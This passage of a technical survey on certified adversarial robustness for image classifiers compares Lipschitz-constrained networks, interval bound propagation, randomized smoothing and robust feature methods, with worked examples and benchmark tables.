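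ReLU also becomes usable if a layer adds its input back to its output. The function x − 2·ReLU(x) equals −|x|, so its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. The CPL and SLL designs use layers of this form. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that ReLU networks with such shortcuts can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the weakness comes from stacking layers without shortcuts rather than from ReLU itself.

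### Why attention is hard to bound

Transformers combine information from different parts of an input through attention, which averages a set of vectors using weights that also depend on the input. Suppose a number x attends to two others, r and −r, with weights proportional to exp(rx) and exp(−rx). The output is r·tanh(rx), whose slope at x = 0 is r². This slope grows without limit as r increases, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for every r.

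Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs are bounded, as *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) explains, and pixel values are bounded. But a finite bound may still be too large for a useful certificate, so researchers have modified attention. One version compares vectors by distance rather than by multiplying them, but its bound grows with the number of vectors. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) shows that attention has a constant of 1 if all its input vectors have length 1. The design in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) has a constant of 1 for changes to the attending vector and a finite constant for changes to the rest of the input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

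### One block of LipNeXt

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents a large network without attention or convolutions. Each block receives a grid with C numbers, called channels, at each position.

1. Add a learned number to all channels at each position, so that later layers can tell positions apart.
2. Multiply the channels at each position by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift one sixteenth of the channels one position to the left, and another sixteenth each to the right, up and down. Values that leave the grid on one side re-enter on the other. Three quarters of the channels stay in place.
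4. Multiply by Rᵀ, which undoes the first rotation. Without the shift, steps 2 to 4 would cancel out.
5. Multiply by a second orthogonal matrix M and add a constant to each channel.
6. Replace three quarters of the channels with their absolute values.

No step can increase the distance between two inputs. Adding fixed numbers, the rotations and the shift all leave the distance unchanged, and taking absolute values either preserves or reduces it. The block therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and so does any stack of such blocks. After the last block, the network computes the Euclidean length of each channel over all positions and passes these lengths to the final classification layer.

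The shift is the only step that moves information between positions. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 85.0% with the standard shift, 62.2% with no shift and 79.0% when every channel was shifted. Hu and colleagues chose a shift because a filter that adds several neighbouring values magnifies some patterns and weakens others. According to their theorem, a filter applied to one channel preserves all distances only if it has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. The theorem applies only when the filter is small compared with the image. On a row of three pixels that wraps around, for example, a filter with weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 also preserves every distance.

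LipNeXt keeps R and M orthogonal through manifold optimisation. Computing a matrix exponential at every update would be slow. Training steps in large networks are small, so the first few terms of the exponential's series are usually enough. For the smallest steps Δ, LipNeXt uses I + Δ + Δ²/2. Small errors accumulate, so after each pass through the data it replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Omitting this correction lowered certified accuracy at 36/255 from 73.2% to 72.3%. LipNeXt also trains with low-precision numbers, so Brau and colleagues caution that its guarantee depends on the arithmetic of the whole process.

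### LipNeXt against earlier designs

The table shows CIFAR-10 results without generated training images. The last three columns give certified accuracy at each ℓ2 radius.

| Design | How it bounds its layers | Weights (millions) | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | Cayley transform at each frequency | 21 | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL | Rescaled weight columns | 136 | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
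| SLL | ReLU layers with shortcuts | 236 | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | Penalty on the estimated constant | 83 | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | Reflections at each frequency | 68 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, smaller | Manifold optimisation | 64 | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, larger | Manifold optimisation | 256 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

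For each column of a weight matrix, AOL adds up the column's overlap with every column, including itself, and divides the column by the square root of the total. This keeps the layer's Lipschitz constant at or below 1 without iterative correction. At a radius of 108/255, AOL's certified accuracy is 5.7 points higher than that of the larger LipNeXt, but its clean accuracy is 13.4 points lower. Both differences may be due to the loss function introduced with AOL rather than to its layers. This loss favours large margins, and Brau and colleagues report that it raises certified accuracy at large radii and lowers clean accuracy.

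Layer design matters less when networks also train on generated images. With this extra data, networks using seven earlier kinds of layer had clean accuracies between 85.4% and 87.2%, and certified accuracies between 76.4% and 78.3% at 36/255. The Cayley transform, which was far behind BRONet in the table, came within one percentage point of BRONet on both measures. A LipNeXt with 512 million weights reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy.

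On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two radii.

| Network | Weights | Clean / certified accuracy, radius 36/255 | Clean / certified accuracy, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% / 37.6% | Not reported |
| BRONet with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% / 40.7% | Not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
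| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

The largest LipNeXt has more than 20 times as many weights as BRONet trained with generated images, but its certified accuracy at radius 36/255 is only half a point higher. Its clean accuracy is 4.7 points higher. At radius 1, LipNeXt's clean accuracy is more than double LiResNet's, and its certified accuracy is 8.2 points higher.

The loss in accuracy is still large. LipNeXt's clean accuracy of 57.0% is about 26 points below the median ordinary ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison, and about 20 points below the average for adversarially trained models from 2024. The usual ℓ∞ limit for adversarially trained models also allows changes up to 43 times as long as LipNeXt's radius of 36/255, though their robustness has not been proven.

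### The dispute over expressive power

Huster, Chiang and Chadha argued in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) that bounds of this kind restrict what a network can represent. Béthune and colleagues quoted their claim as an example of a common misconception.

Huster and colleagues proved that a classifier with a small Lipschitz constant can be both accurate and robust. If examples of different classes are always more than c apart, some function with a constant of 2/c classifies them all correctly and withstands any change shorter than c/2. The function equals 1 or −1 at each example, depending on the class, and changes linearly to zero at a distance of c/2. In CIFAR-10, 95% of images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class, so such a function could certify them up to a radius of 2.29, about 16 times 36/255. But it would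 only memorise those images, and Huster and colleagues expected it to do badly on new ones.

They objected to ReLU networks whose Lipschitz bound is the product of the layer bounds. They proved a limit on how much the score's slope can change along any straight line through the input space. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the sizes of all the slope changes plus the sizes of the slopes at both ends total at most twice the product of the layer bounds. For |x| the total is 4, so the product must be at least 2. For a zigzag with ten turns and slopes of 1 and −1, the total is 22, so the product must be at least 11, although the true Lipschitz constant is 1. The certificate therefore understates a network's robustness more when the score has to rise and fall more often.

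A related limit appeared in experiments on a small MNIST network. Penalising the product of the layer bounds improved certified accuracy at first, but heavier penalties lowered clean accuracy without certifying robustness to larger input changes. The same happened on the training images, so the networks were underfitting rather than overfitting.

Béthune and colleagues replied that the constraint doesn't limit which decision boundaries a network can have. Dividing the output of any network with a finite constant L by L gives a network with a constant of 1 that makes the same decisions. They also proved that, for essentially any division of the inputs into two classes, there is a function with a constant of 1 whose boundary matches that division and whose slope is 1 almost everywhere.

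A constrained network trained on CIFAR-100 images with random labels fitted 99.8% of those labels, and for 91% of the training images its predictions still matched the labels under perturbations within a radius of 36/255. On test images, its clean accuracy was 1%, no better than guessing, and its robust accuracy was zero. A constrained network can evidently memorise arbitrary labels, and being robust around its training images does not make it accurate on new ones.

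Both sides are right because they make different claims. Dividing a network's outputs by its Lipschitz constant changes neither its decisions nor its tiny certified radii. With L = 1,000, the margin of 0.6 in the earlier example becomes 0.0006, and the radius is still 0.000424. The argument therefore shows that constrained networks can be accurate, but it doesn't show that they can also have useful certificates. Huster and colleagues were concerned with the size of the certificates, and called for networks that could represent any function with a given constant and have a tight bound. GroupSort was a direct step towards this.

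### How the loss function sets the trade-off

A constrained network cannot increase its scores freely, so the loss function determines how it uses its limited slope. Béthune and colleagues multiplied the scores by a temperature τ before computing the cross-entropy loss. With two classes and a single score f, the loss on a correctly classified image is log(1 + exp(−τ|f|)).

If f = 0.6, the loss is 0.44 at temperature τ = 1 and 0.008 at τ = 8. At τ = 1, the network can still reduce its loss considerably by widening the margin on an image it already classifies correctly. At τ = 8, widening that margin barely reduces the loss, so training concentrates on the remaining mistakes. The table gives their results for one small network on CIFAR-10.

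| Temperature τ | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Under PGD, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8% | 30.8% | 52.5% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 42.9% | 56.8% | 13.1% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 44.6% | 53.5% | 23.1% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 43.3% | 48.2% | 29.3% |
| 0.5 | 45.0% | 39.8% | 43.4% | 30.4% |
| 0.25 | 40.6% | 37.0% | 39.5% | 29.7% |

Standard software uses τ = 1 by default, which here gave clean accuracy almost 12 points lower than τ = 8. Béthune and colleagues argue that this default is partly why constrained networks have a poor reputation. Another of their small networks reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a well-chosen loss.

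Very low temperatures are no use either. As τ approaches zero, training maximises the average certified distance, with the distance counted as negative for misclassified points. Béthune and colleagues proved that the resulting classifier can be barely better than guessing, even when the two classes don't overlap. A few points far from the boundary can outweigh many close to it in this average.

### Why constrained networks still lose accuracy

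CIFAR-10 images are easily far enough apart to allow certificates at a radius of 36/255, and suitable activations can represent the decision boundaries. The remaining loss of accuracy has several other causes.

One is that the certificates are loose. At τ = 8, PGD left 52.5% of answers correct at 36/255 while the certificates covered only 30.8%, so many answers may have been robust without a proof. At τ = 0.25 the gap was 2.5 points, but clean accuracy had fallen by 22 points. The certificate approaches the true distance to the boundary only when the network's scores change at nearly the full permitted rate, and training for this leaves the network less able to fit difficult images.

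A shortage of training images also contributes. When Hu and colleagues added generated images, the clean accuracy of the LipNeXt with 256 million weights rose from 85.0% to 88.2%, and its certified accuracy rose from 73.2% to 79.2%. Without these images, enlarging the network raised clean accuracy but eventually lowered certified accuracy, a drop they attribute to robust overfitting. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 points of certified accuracy.

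On ImageNet, the networks may be too small. In tests on 400 of its classes, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers helped less, adding half a point of clean accuracy and no certified accuracy.

Constrained networks also train slowly, so short experiments can overstate how much accuracy they lose. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), small networks trained with a Lipschitz loss gained 0.12 points of clean accuracy on MNIST and lost 2.66 on CIFAR-10. All the networks trained for 50 passes through the data, and the constrained ones converged more slowly. The networks in *LiST* (2026) took about 2,200 passes to converge on CIFAR-10. They also could not use ordinary batch normalisation, a standard training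 aid that rescales each layer's activations, because the rescaling would break the Lipschitz bound.

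## Certificates from interval bounds and from random noise

A Lipschitz constant has to hold for every possible image. Two other methods compute a certificate for each image separately. Interval bound propagation tracks the range of values each unit could take under attack, and researchers use it mainly against ℓ∞ changes. Randomized smoothing classifies thousands of noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label, and it works best against ℓ2 changes. Both methods lower clean accuracy. Interval bound propagation does so by constraining training, and randomized smoothing does so mainly because noise hides detail.

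### Following bounds through a network

Suppose an attacker may change each input value by at most ε. Every input then lies in an interval with a centre c and a radius r = ε. After a linear layer with weights W and constants b, the intervals have

centre Wc + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is W with all its minus signs removed. ReLU never decreases, so its output lies between the ReLU of the lower end and the ReLU of the upper end.

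For example, let the inputs be 0.5 and 0.2, with ε = 0.1, and let a unit compute 2x₁ − 3x₂. The centre is 0.4 and the radius is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, so the sum lies between −0.1 and 0.9. After the ReLU, the interval runs from 0 to 0.9, and the next layer takes this interval as input. If the lower bound on the true class's final score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's, no change within the budget can alter the answer.

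For a single linear layer, the bounds are exact, and the radius is the same ε Σ|w| as in the linear account of fragility. The bounds can become too wide when a later layer combines quantities that depend on the same input. For example, x − x is always zero, but if x lies in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic bounds the difference by [−2, 2] because it treats the two copies of x as if they could vary independently.

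These errors multiply from layer to layer. Rotating a pair of numbers by 45° and then back again leaves the pair unchanged, but the interval for each number grows from [−1, 1] to [−√2, √2] and then to [−2, 2]. After ten round trips, it is [−1,024, 1,024]. The same rotations would not increase an ℓ2 Lipschitz bound.

### Training on the bounds

In an ordinary network, the intervals are far too wide to prove anything. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) therefore trained networks on the bounds themselves in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. Their loss combines the lower bound on the true class's score with the upper bounds on the other classes' scores. This gives an upper bound on the worst loss an attacker could cause, whereas PGD in adversarial training finds only a lower bound. To keep training stable, they gradually raised ε from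 zero and shifted weight from the clean loss to the loss computed from the bounds. At ε = 8/255, their CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 49.5% and a certified accuracy of 32.0%.

Training can narrow the intervals by shrinking weights or switching units off. A ReLU unit whose upper bound is negative always outputs zero, so it adds no width to the next layer. Training also penalises features that rely on cancellation, such as the difference between two overlapping patterns, because the interval for the difference is as wide as the two patterns' intervals combined. Such features may actually be robust, but the network learns simpler ones instead and is less accurate as a result.

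Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, divided the true width of a network's output range by the width that interval arithmetic gives, to estimate how strongly training had constrained the network. A ratio near 1 means the bounds are almost exact, which requires severe restrictions on the weights. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the networks with the lowest ratios had the highest certified accuracy, so the heavier constraints seem to have done more harm than good. Networks trained for 8/255 had much higher ratios, and among them a lower ratio did not reliably go with higher certified accuracy.

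Some methods get tighter bounds by bounding each unit with linear functions of the input, so that x − x comes out as zero. Yet networks trained on these bounds usually do worse than those trained on interval bounds. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to the interval loss changing more smoothly as the weights change, which makes it easier to minimise.

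### What interval bounds cannot prove

Interval bounds have some limits that better training cannot remove. Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true statement about its robustness at those points that interval bounds cannot prove.

Their stronger result covers networks with one hidden layer. The points are spaced 2 apart, so a perfect classifier could withstand any change shorter than 1. For every radius α below 1, they found a set of these points, with a size of order 1/α, that no such network can classify with an interval certificate at that radius.

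A rough calculation shows where 1/α comes from. In a row of n points whose classes alternate, a score that zigzags between 1 and −1 changes slope by 2 at each point, and each change needs its own hidden unit. At one end of the row, at least half of these units are active. Their slopes mostly cancel in the real score, but interval arithmetic ignores the cancellation, so each active unit adds 2α to the radius of the bound. The total is at least nα, so once n exceeds 1/α the interval contains both positive and negative scores. With α = 0.1, slightly more than ten points are enough. Huster and colleagues found a similar problem with products of layer bounds, which also grow with the number of slope changes.

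Deeper networks can avoid this second limit. Baader, Mirman and Vechev earlier proved that, for any continuous function, some ReLU network approximates it with interval bounds as close to exact as desired. The proof does not show that training would find such a network.

### Mixing bounds with attacks

Newer methods relax the constraint by combining the interval loss, which is too pessimistic, with an attack, which is too optimistic:

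- SABR finds an adversarial example with PGD and propagates intervals only for a small box around it, instead of for the whole budget.
- TAPS uses intervals in the first part of the network and PGD in the second, so that their errors partly cancel.
- MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the two losses, (1 − α)·L_PGD + α·L_IBP.

None of these losses is guaranteed to exceed the true worst case, so robustness has to be proved after training. A slower verifier splits the problem into cases, according to whether each uncertain ReLU unit is on or off, and computes tighter bounds for each. The number of cases can grow exponentially with network size, so evaluators set a time limit, often about 1,000 seconds per image.

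Two more methods train a new network using an adversarially trained "teacher" network. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the new network to reproduce the teacher's features. AD-CERT, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) introduced in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trains the new network so that its class probabilities on attacked images match the teacher's on clean images.

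Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) asked in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* how much of the reported progress came from better tuning. For each method, they ran the same automatic search for the training settings that gave the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy. The table gives CIFAR-10 results. All the networks have the same seven-layer convolutional design except SortNet, which sorts its inputs instead of using ReLU and has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

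| Method | Source | Clean / certified accuracy, 2/255 | Clean / certified accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | Mao and colleagues | 67.5% / 56.0% | 48.5% / 35.3% |
| Intervals only, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 69.2% / 56.0% | 51.0% / 35.4% |
| MTL-IBP | Mao and colleagues | 78.8% / 64.4% | 54.3% / 35.4% |
| SABR, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 82.0% / 64.1% | 54.9% / 35.0% |
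| CC-Dist | De Palma | 81.6% / 64.4% | 55.2% / 35.1% |
| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% |
| SortNet | Cited by Melis and colleagues | 67.7% / 56.9% | 54.8% / 40.4% |

The mixed methods have improved both accuracies considerably at 2/255, but progress has almost stopped at 8/255. The best ReLU network there certifies only 3.8 points more than the one from 2018, and half a point more than a well-tuned network trained on intervals alone. SortNet does better at 8/255, and De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limitation there.

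The figures may also be slightly too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose their training settings by looking at test results. When Kaulen and colleagues chose them on separate images, the trade-offs were almost always worse. Verification is also slow. Their selected MTL-IBP networks took 1,311 hours to verify at 2/255, though a limit of 100 seconds per image cut this to 208 hours without changing the conclusions.

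The remaining loss comes from training rather than from weak proofs. At 8/255, AutoAttack left 36.7% of AD-CERT's answers correct, and the verifier proved robustness for 35.8%, so almost all the robust answers have a proof. But the network's clean accuracy was almost 20 points below its teacher's and about 38 below the 91.3% that ordinary training gives the same design. At 2/255, it was 9.5 points below the teacher's. The teachers were almost impossible to certify, and the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images it tried.

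### A vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing needs no bounds on individual layers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classify the noisy image, and repeat this many times with fresh noise. The answer is the class that wins most often. If the winning class has a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up has p_B, no change with an ℓ2 length below

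(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The guarantee holds because the original image and one altered by a short change produce largely the same noisy copies, so the votes cannot differ much. The winning class's share of the votes drops fastest when a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change separates that class from the rest. A change of length r then lowers the share from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). In the example, a change of length 0.64 lowers it from 0.9 to 0.5. Because this is the worst case, the certificate is valid for any classifier, however large or irregular.

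### Why more noise costs accuracy

Doubling σ would double the radius if the vote shares stayed fixed, but they change because noise hides details that the classifier needs. Suppose that the winning share is 0.99 at σ = 0.25, 0.9 at σ = 0.5 and 0.7 at σ = 1, and that the runner-up gets all the other votes. The radii are then 0.58, 0.64 and 0.52, so beyond some point more noise makes the certified radius smaller. More noise also makes the classifier get some images wrong that it had classified correctly.

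Training the classifier on noisy images reduces the accuracy it loses to noise, but much of the loss remains. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) lists CIFAR-10 results for Cohen and colleagues' method. A network with 75% clean accuracy had 61% certified accuracy at radius 0.25, and one with 66% clean accuracy had 22% certified accuracy at radius 1.

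### The cost of counting votes

Nobody can compute the true shares, so evaluators estimate them from a sample. Hedayatnia and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to pick the likely winner and another 10,000 to estimate its share. They calculate the radius from a cautious estimate of that share, which keeps the chance of certifying too large a radius to at most 0.1% per image. At test time, the system gives no answer if the vote is too close. Brau and colleagues name the heavy computation and the probabilistic guarantee as the method's two main drawbacks.

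The number of sampled copies also limits the certified radius. Even if all 10,000 copies vote for the same class, the evaluator can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the class's true share is at least 0.9993. Assigning the rest to the runner-up gives a certified radius of 3.2σ, or 1.60 at σ = 0.5. Ten times as many copies would raise the limit to 1.91. Certifying a radius of 3 at this noise level would take about 7 billion copies, so in practice large radii require stronger noise.

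### Removing the noise before classifying

A classifier trained on clean photographs does badly on noisy ones. Denoised smoothing therefore passes each noisy copy through a separate denoising network before classifying it. The guarantee still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together are also a classifier.

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser. They rescaled the noisy image to match the denoising stage whose noise level corresponds to σ, used the model to estimate all the noise at once, and subtracted it. A single step is faster than the usual series of steps and avoids accumulating errors. With a standard pre-trained classifier, they certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5.

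The denoised picture is not the original. If e is the noise that was added, in units of σ, and ê is the model's estimate, the result is

x + σ(e − ê).

Any error in the estimate is multiplied by σ, so stronger noise leaves the denoised images more distorted and less like those the classifier was trained on. Training the classifier on denoised images reduces this problem. Hedayatnia and colleagues also adjusted the noise during training, using a gradient step like those in PGD, to produce denoised images that were especially hard for the classifier to label correctly.

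The table shows their ImageNet results. The radii up to 1.5 use σ = 0.5, and the larger ones use σ = 1.

| Classifier training | Clean accuracy, σ = 0.5 | Certified, radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Clean accuracy, σ = 1 | Certified, radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 73% | 62% | 54% | 40% | 59% | 30% | 13% |
| Denoised images | 76% | 68% | 59% | 49% | 67% | 39% | 22% |
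| Denoised images with adjusted noise | 79% | 74% | 64% | 56% | 68% | 40% | 29% |

These figures come from 100 test images, so each has a margin of error of up to about 10 points. The first row also comes from a rerun with a smaller classifier than Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used, which probably explains why it shows 62% at radius 0.5 instead of 71%. The improvement over the 2022 record at that radius is therefore uncertain.

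Smoothing is still far ahead of deterministic certificates on ImageNet. At radius 1, its certified accuracy is 64%, compared with 22.4% for the largest LipNeXt model of Hu and colleagues (2026). The comparison favours smoothing somewhat, because smoothing builds on a pre-trained classifier and a pre-trained diffusion model, and its guarantee is weaker. It also has to run each noisy copy of an image through a diffusion model with 552 million weights and a classifier with 87 million, while LipNeXt certifies an image in one run. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) presents a method that is 9 to 12 times faster than the diffusion systems, but its certified accuracy on ImageNet is lower.

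### Shrinking decision regions

Voting can change the answer even if the base classifier is perfect. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2021), Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues proved that voting shrinks the decision regions of some classes, so these classes lose more accuracy than others.

Suppose one class occupies a ball of radius R in the space of CIFAR-10 images and another class surrounds it. With σ = 0.5, the noise has an ℓ2 length of about 0.5 × √3,072 ≈ 27.7 and is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction. By Pythagoras' theorem, a noisy copy of an image at distance s from the centre lands about √(s² + 27.7²) from the centre. The inner class therefore wins the vote only if s is below √(R² − 27.7²). Its region shrinks to a radius of about 11.5 when R is 30 and disappears when R is 27.

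Real class regions have more complicated shapes, but any region that the noise can easily push inputs out of is at risk of shrinking. Mohapatra and colleagues also showed that training on noisy images does not necessarily prevent this.

### The barrier for ℓ∞ changes

Smoothing can in principle certify an ℓ∞ budget too, by covering the largest ℓ2 change the budget allows, but the size of that change grows with the square root of the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, it is 1.74. With pixel values from 0 to 1, certifying that radius requires σ = 0.75 even if 99% of the noisy copies agree. For ImageNet at 4/255, the change is 6.09 and σ would have to be 2.6, enough noise to hide the picture.

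Other kinds of noise do not solve the problem. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020), Blum, Dick and colleagues proved a limit on any noise distribution that guarantees ℓ∞ robustness for every possible base classifier. For a given gap between the top two classes, the noise's standard deviation must grow at least in proportion to ε√d on 99% of the d pixel values. A method could still avoid this limit by using more information about the base classifier than its votes.

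## Features made robust by construction

Adversarial training and the certified methods make a whole classifier robust. Another approach is to find features that small changes to an image cannot move far, and then train an ordinary classifier on them. If an attack moves the features by at most 0.1, and the classifier's scores change at most twice as fast as the features, no score can change by more than 0.2. Finding stable features that still differ enough between images to tell classes apart is much harder than finding features that are merely stable. A feature that always equals 5, for example, is perfectly robust but carries no information about the image. So far, features that are both stable and useful have worked mainly on small or simple datasets, or as additions to adversarially trained networks.

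### Features from a graph of nearby images

In *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) looked for robust features without using labels. Their function F assigns one number to each of the n images in a dataset. The numbers must average zero and their squares must add up to 1, which rules out constant features. Reordering the images must reorder the numbers in the same way. F is (ε, δ) robust for the dataset if moving each image by up to ε never changes the list of n numbers by more than δ in Euclidean distance.

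They construct F in three steps.

1. Link every pair of images whose distance is at most a threshold T.
2. Write down the Laplacian L of this graph, a matrix with each image's number of links on the diagonal, −1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere.
3. Find the eigenvector of L with the second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, and scale it to length 1. Its entries are the features.

For any list of values v,

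vᵀLv = Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)², where the sum covers all linked pairs.

The second eigenvector minimizes this sum among all lists that average zero and have Euclidean length 1, so it tends to give nearby images similar values. The next eigenvectors serve as further features.

An attack of size ε changes the distance between two images by at most 2ε. The attacked graph therefore keeps every link of length up to T − 2ε and gains none longer than T + 2ε. Let λ⁻ and λ⁺ be the eigenvalues of the graphs with these two thresholds. Garg and colleagues proved that the features move by at most

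2√2 · √((λ₂⁺ − λ₂⁻)/(λ₃⁻ − λ₂⁻)).

This ignores a possible reversal of all the signs, which makes no difference to a linear classifier trained on the features.

For example, suppose four points lie on a line at 0, 2, 12 and 14, with T = 6 and ε = 1. The graph links the first two points to each other and the last two to each other, and the features are ½, ½, −½ and −½. No attack can bring the two pairs closer than 8 or stretch either pair beyond 4, so the links never change. Both λ₂⁺ and λ₂⁻ are zero, and so is the bound.

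If the second pair is at 9 and 11 instead, an attacker can link the pairs by moving the points at 2 and 9 to 3 and 8. The features become 0.65, 0.27, −0.27 and −0.65, a change of length 0.39. The bound is now 1.53, which is too large to be useful, because two lists of length 1 are never more than 1.41 apart once their signs match.

Garg and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every other way of choosing features. If any function is (ε, δ) robust for a dataset, then the spectral feature with threshold 2ε/3 moves, under changes of up to ε/6, by at most

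δ · √(8(d + 1)/(λ₃ − λ₂)).

Here d is the largest number of neighbours that any image has within distance ε, and the eigenvalues belong to the graph with threshold ε/3. A very fragile spectral feature can therefore show that no robust feature exists. Intuitively, an attacker with budget ε can turn an image into any other image within ε of it, so a robust feature must give both images similar values.

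This limit is mainly of theoretical interest because it is infinite when the graph has three or more separate pieces, which makes λ₂ and λ₃ both zero. At ε = 0.5, the threshold ε/3 is only 0.17, far less than the usual distance between CIFAR-10 images of different classes, so the CIFAR-10 graph would split into many pieces.

### Tests on spheres and digits

Spectral features can separate points on two concentric spheres, an artificial problem on which some other classifiers fail. With radii of 1 and 1.3, for example, two random points in many dimensions are about 1.41 apart if both are on the inner sphere, 1.84 if both are on the outer sphere, and 1.64 if they are on different spheres. A nearest-neighbour classifier misclassifies the outer points because their nearest neighbours are on the inner sphere. Linking points closer together than a threshold slightly above 1.41 connects the inner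 points to one another and leaves the outer points isolated, and small perturbations do not change this.

For MNIST, Garg and colleagues built a graph of 11,000 digits and trained a linear classifier on 20 eigenvectors. The best version weighted each link by distance instead of using a cut-off. Against larger perturbations, it was more accurate than a small adversarially trained network. But the researchers tested both on images built to fool the network. They did not design an attack for the spectral classifier because computing gradients through the eigenvectors is very slow, and they acknowledge that stronger attacks might lower the classifier's accuracy.

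They also computed their upper bound for each of the 45 pairs of digits and compared it with the error of adversarially trained networks under attack. The correlation was 0.52 after they removed an outlier, so the graph gives some indication of how hard a pair is to separate robustly.

The method scales badly because it needs the distance between every pair of images. The 11,000 digits form about 60 million pairs, and ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would form about 800 billion. Pixel distance is also a poor measure of whether two photographs show similar things.

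### Projections that limit how far a change spreads

Keeping only a few directions of the input is another way to get stable features, and it takes less computation. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the r directions that capture most of the variation in a dataset. *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2019) adds a robustness requirement to PCA. For a projection Π onto r directions, let κ be the greatest length of Πz over all changes z whose entries are at most 1 in absolute value. An attack of ℓ∞ size at most ε can then move the projected input by at most εκ.

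For a single direction v of length 1, κ is Σ|vⱼ|, the same sum of absolute weights as in the linear account of fragility. It is 32 if v weights 1,024 inputs equally and 1 if v uses only one input, so robust directions depend on few inputs. Finding the best robust projection is computationally intractable, but the paper's efficient algorithm comes within a constant factor of the best κ, with at most about three times the squared error.

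For CIFAR-10, they rewrote each colour channel in the discrete cosine basis, which describes it by the strengths of 1,024 wave patterns. They then found 200-dimensional projections of each channel that kept over 99% of the signal and had a κ of 19 to 21, compared with 32 for the full 1,024 dimensions. The basis matters because any projection of the pixel values that preserves overall brightness has a κ of 32. Brightening every pixel by ε is a change of length 32ε, and such a projection leaves it intact.

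The lower κ therefore protects against small changes to every wave strength, rather than to every pixel. Small pixel changes can add up to a large change in one wave strength. For example, brightening every pixel by 8/255 changes a single wave strength by 32 times that amount.

*Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (Awasthi, Jain and colleagues, 2020) combines projections with randomized smoothing. Keeping 200 of 1,024 dimensions removes about 80% of the noise's energy but little of the image, so more of the noisy copies get the same label. The usual smoothing guarantee still holds, as it does with a denoiser.

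In the CIFAR-10 comparison, both the new and the earlier networks used adversarial training. Among networks with at least 35% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1, the projection raised clean accuracy from about 50% to 65%. At very small radii, the earlier method did better because the projection discards some useful detail.

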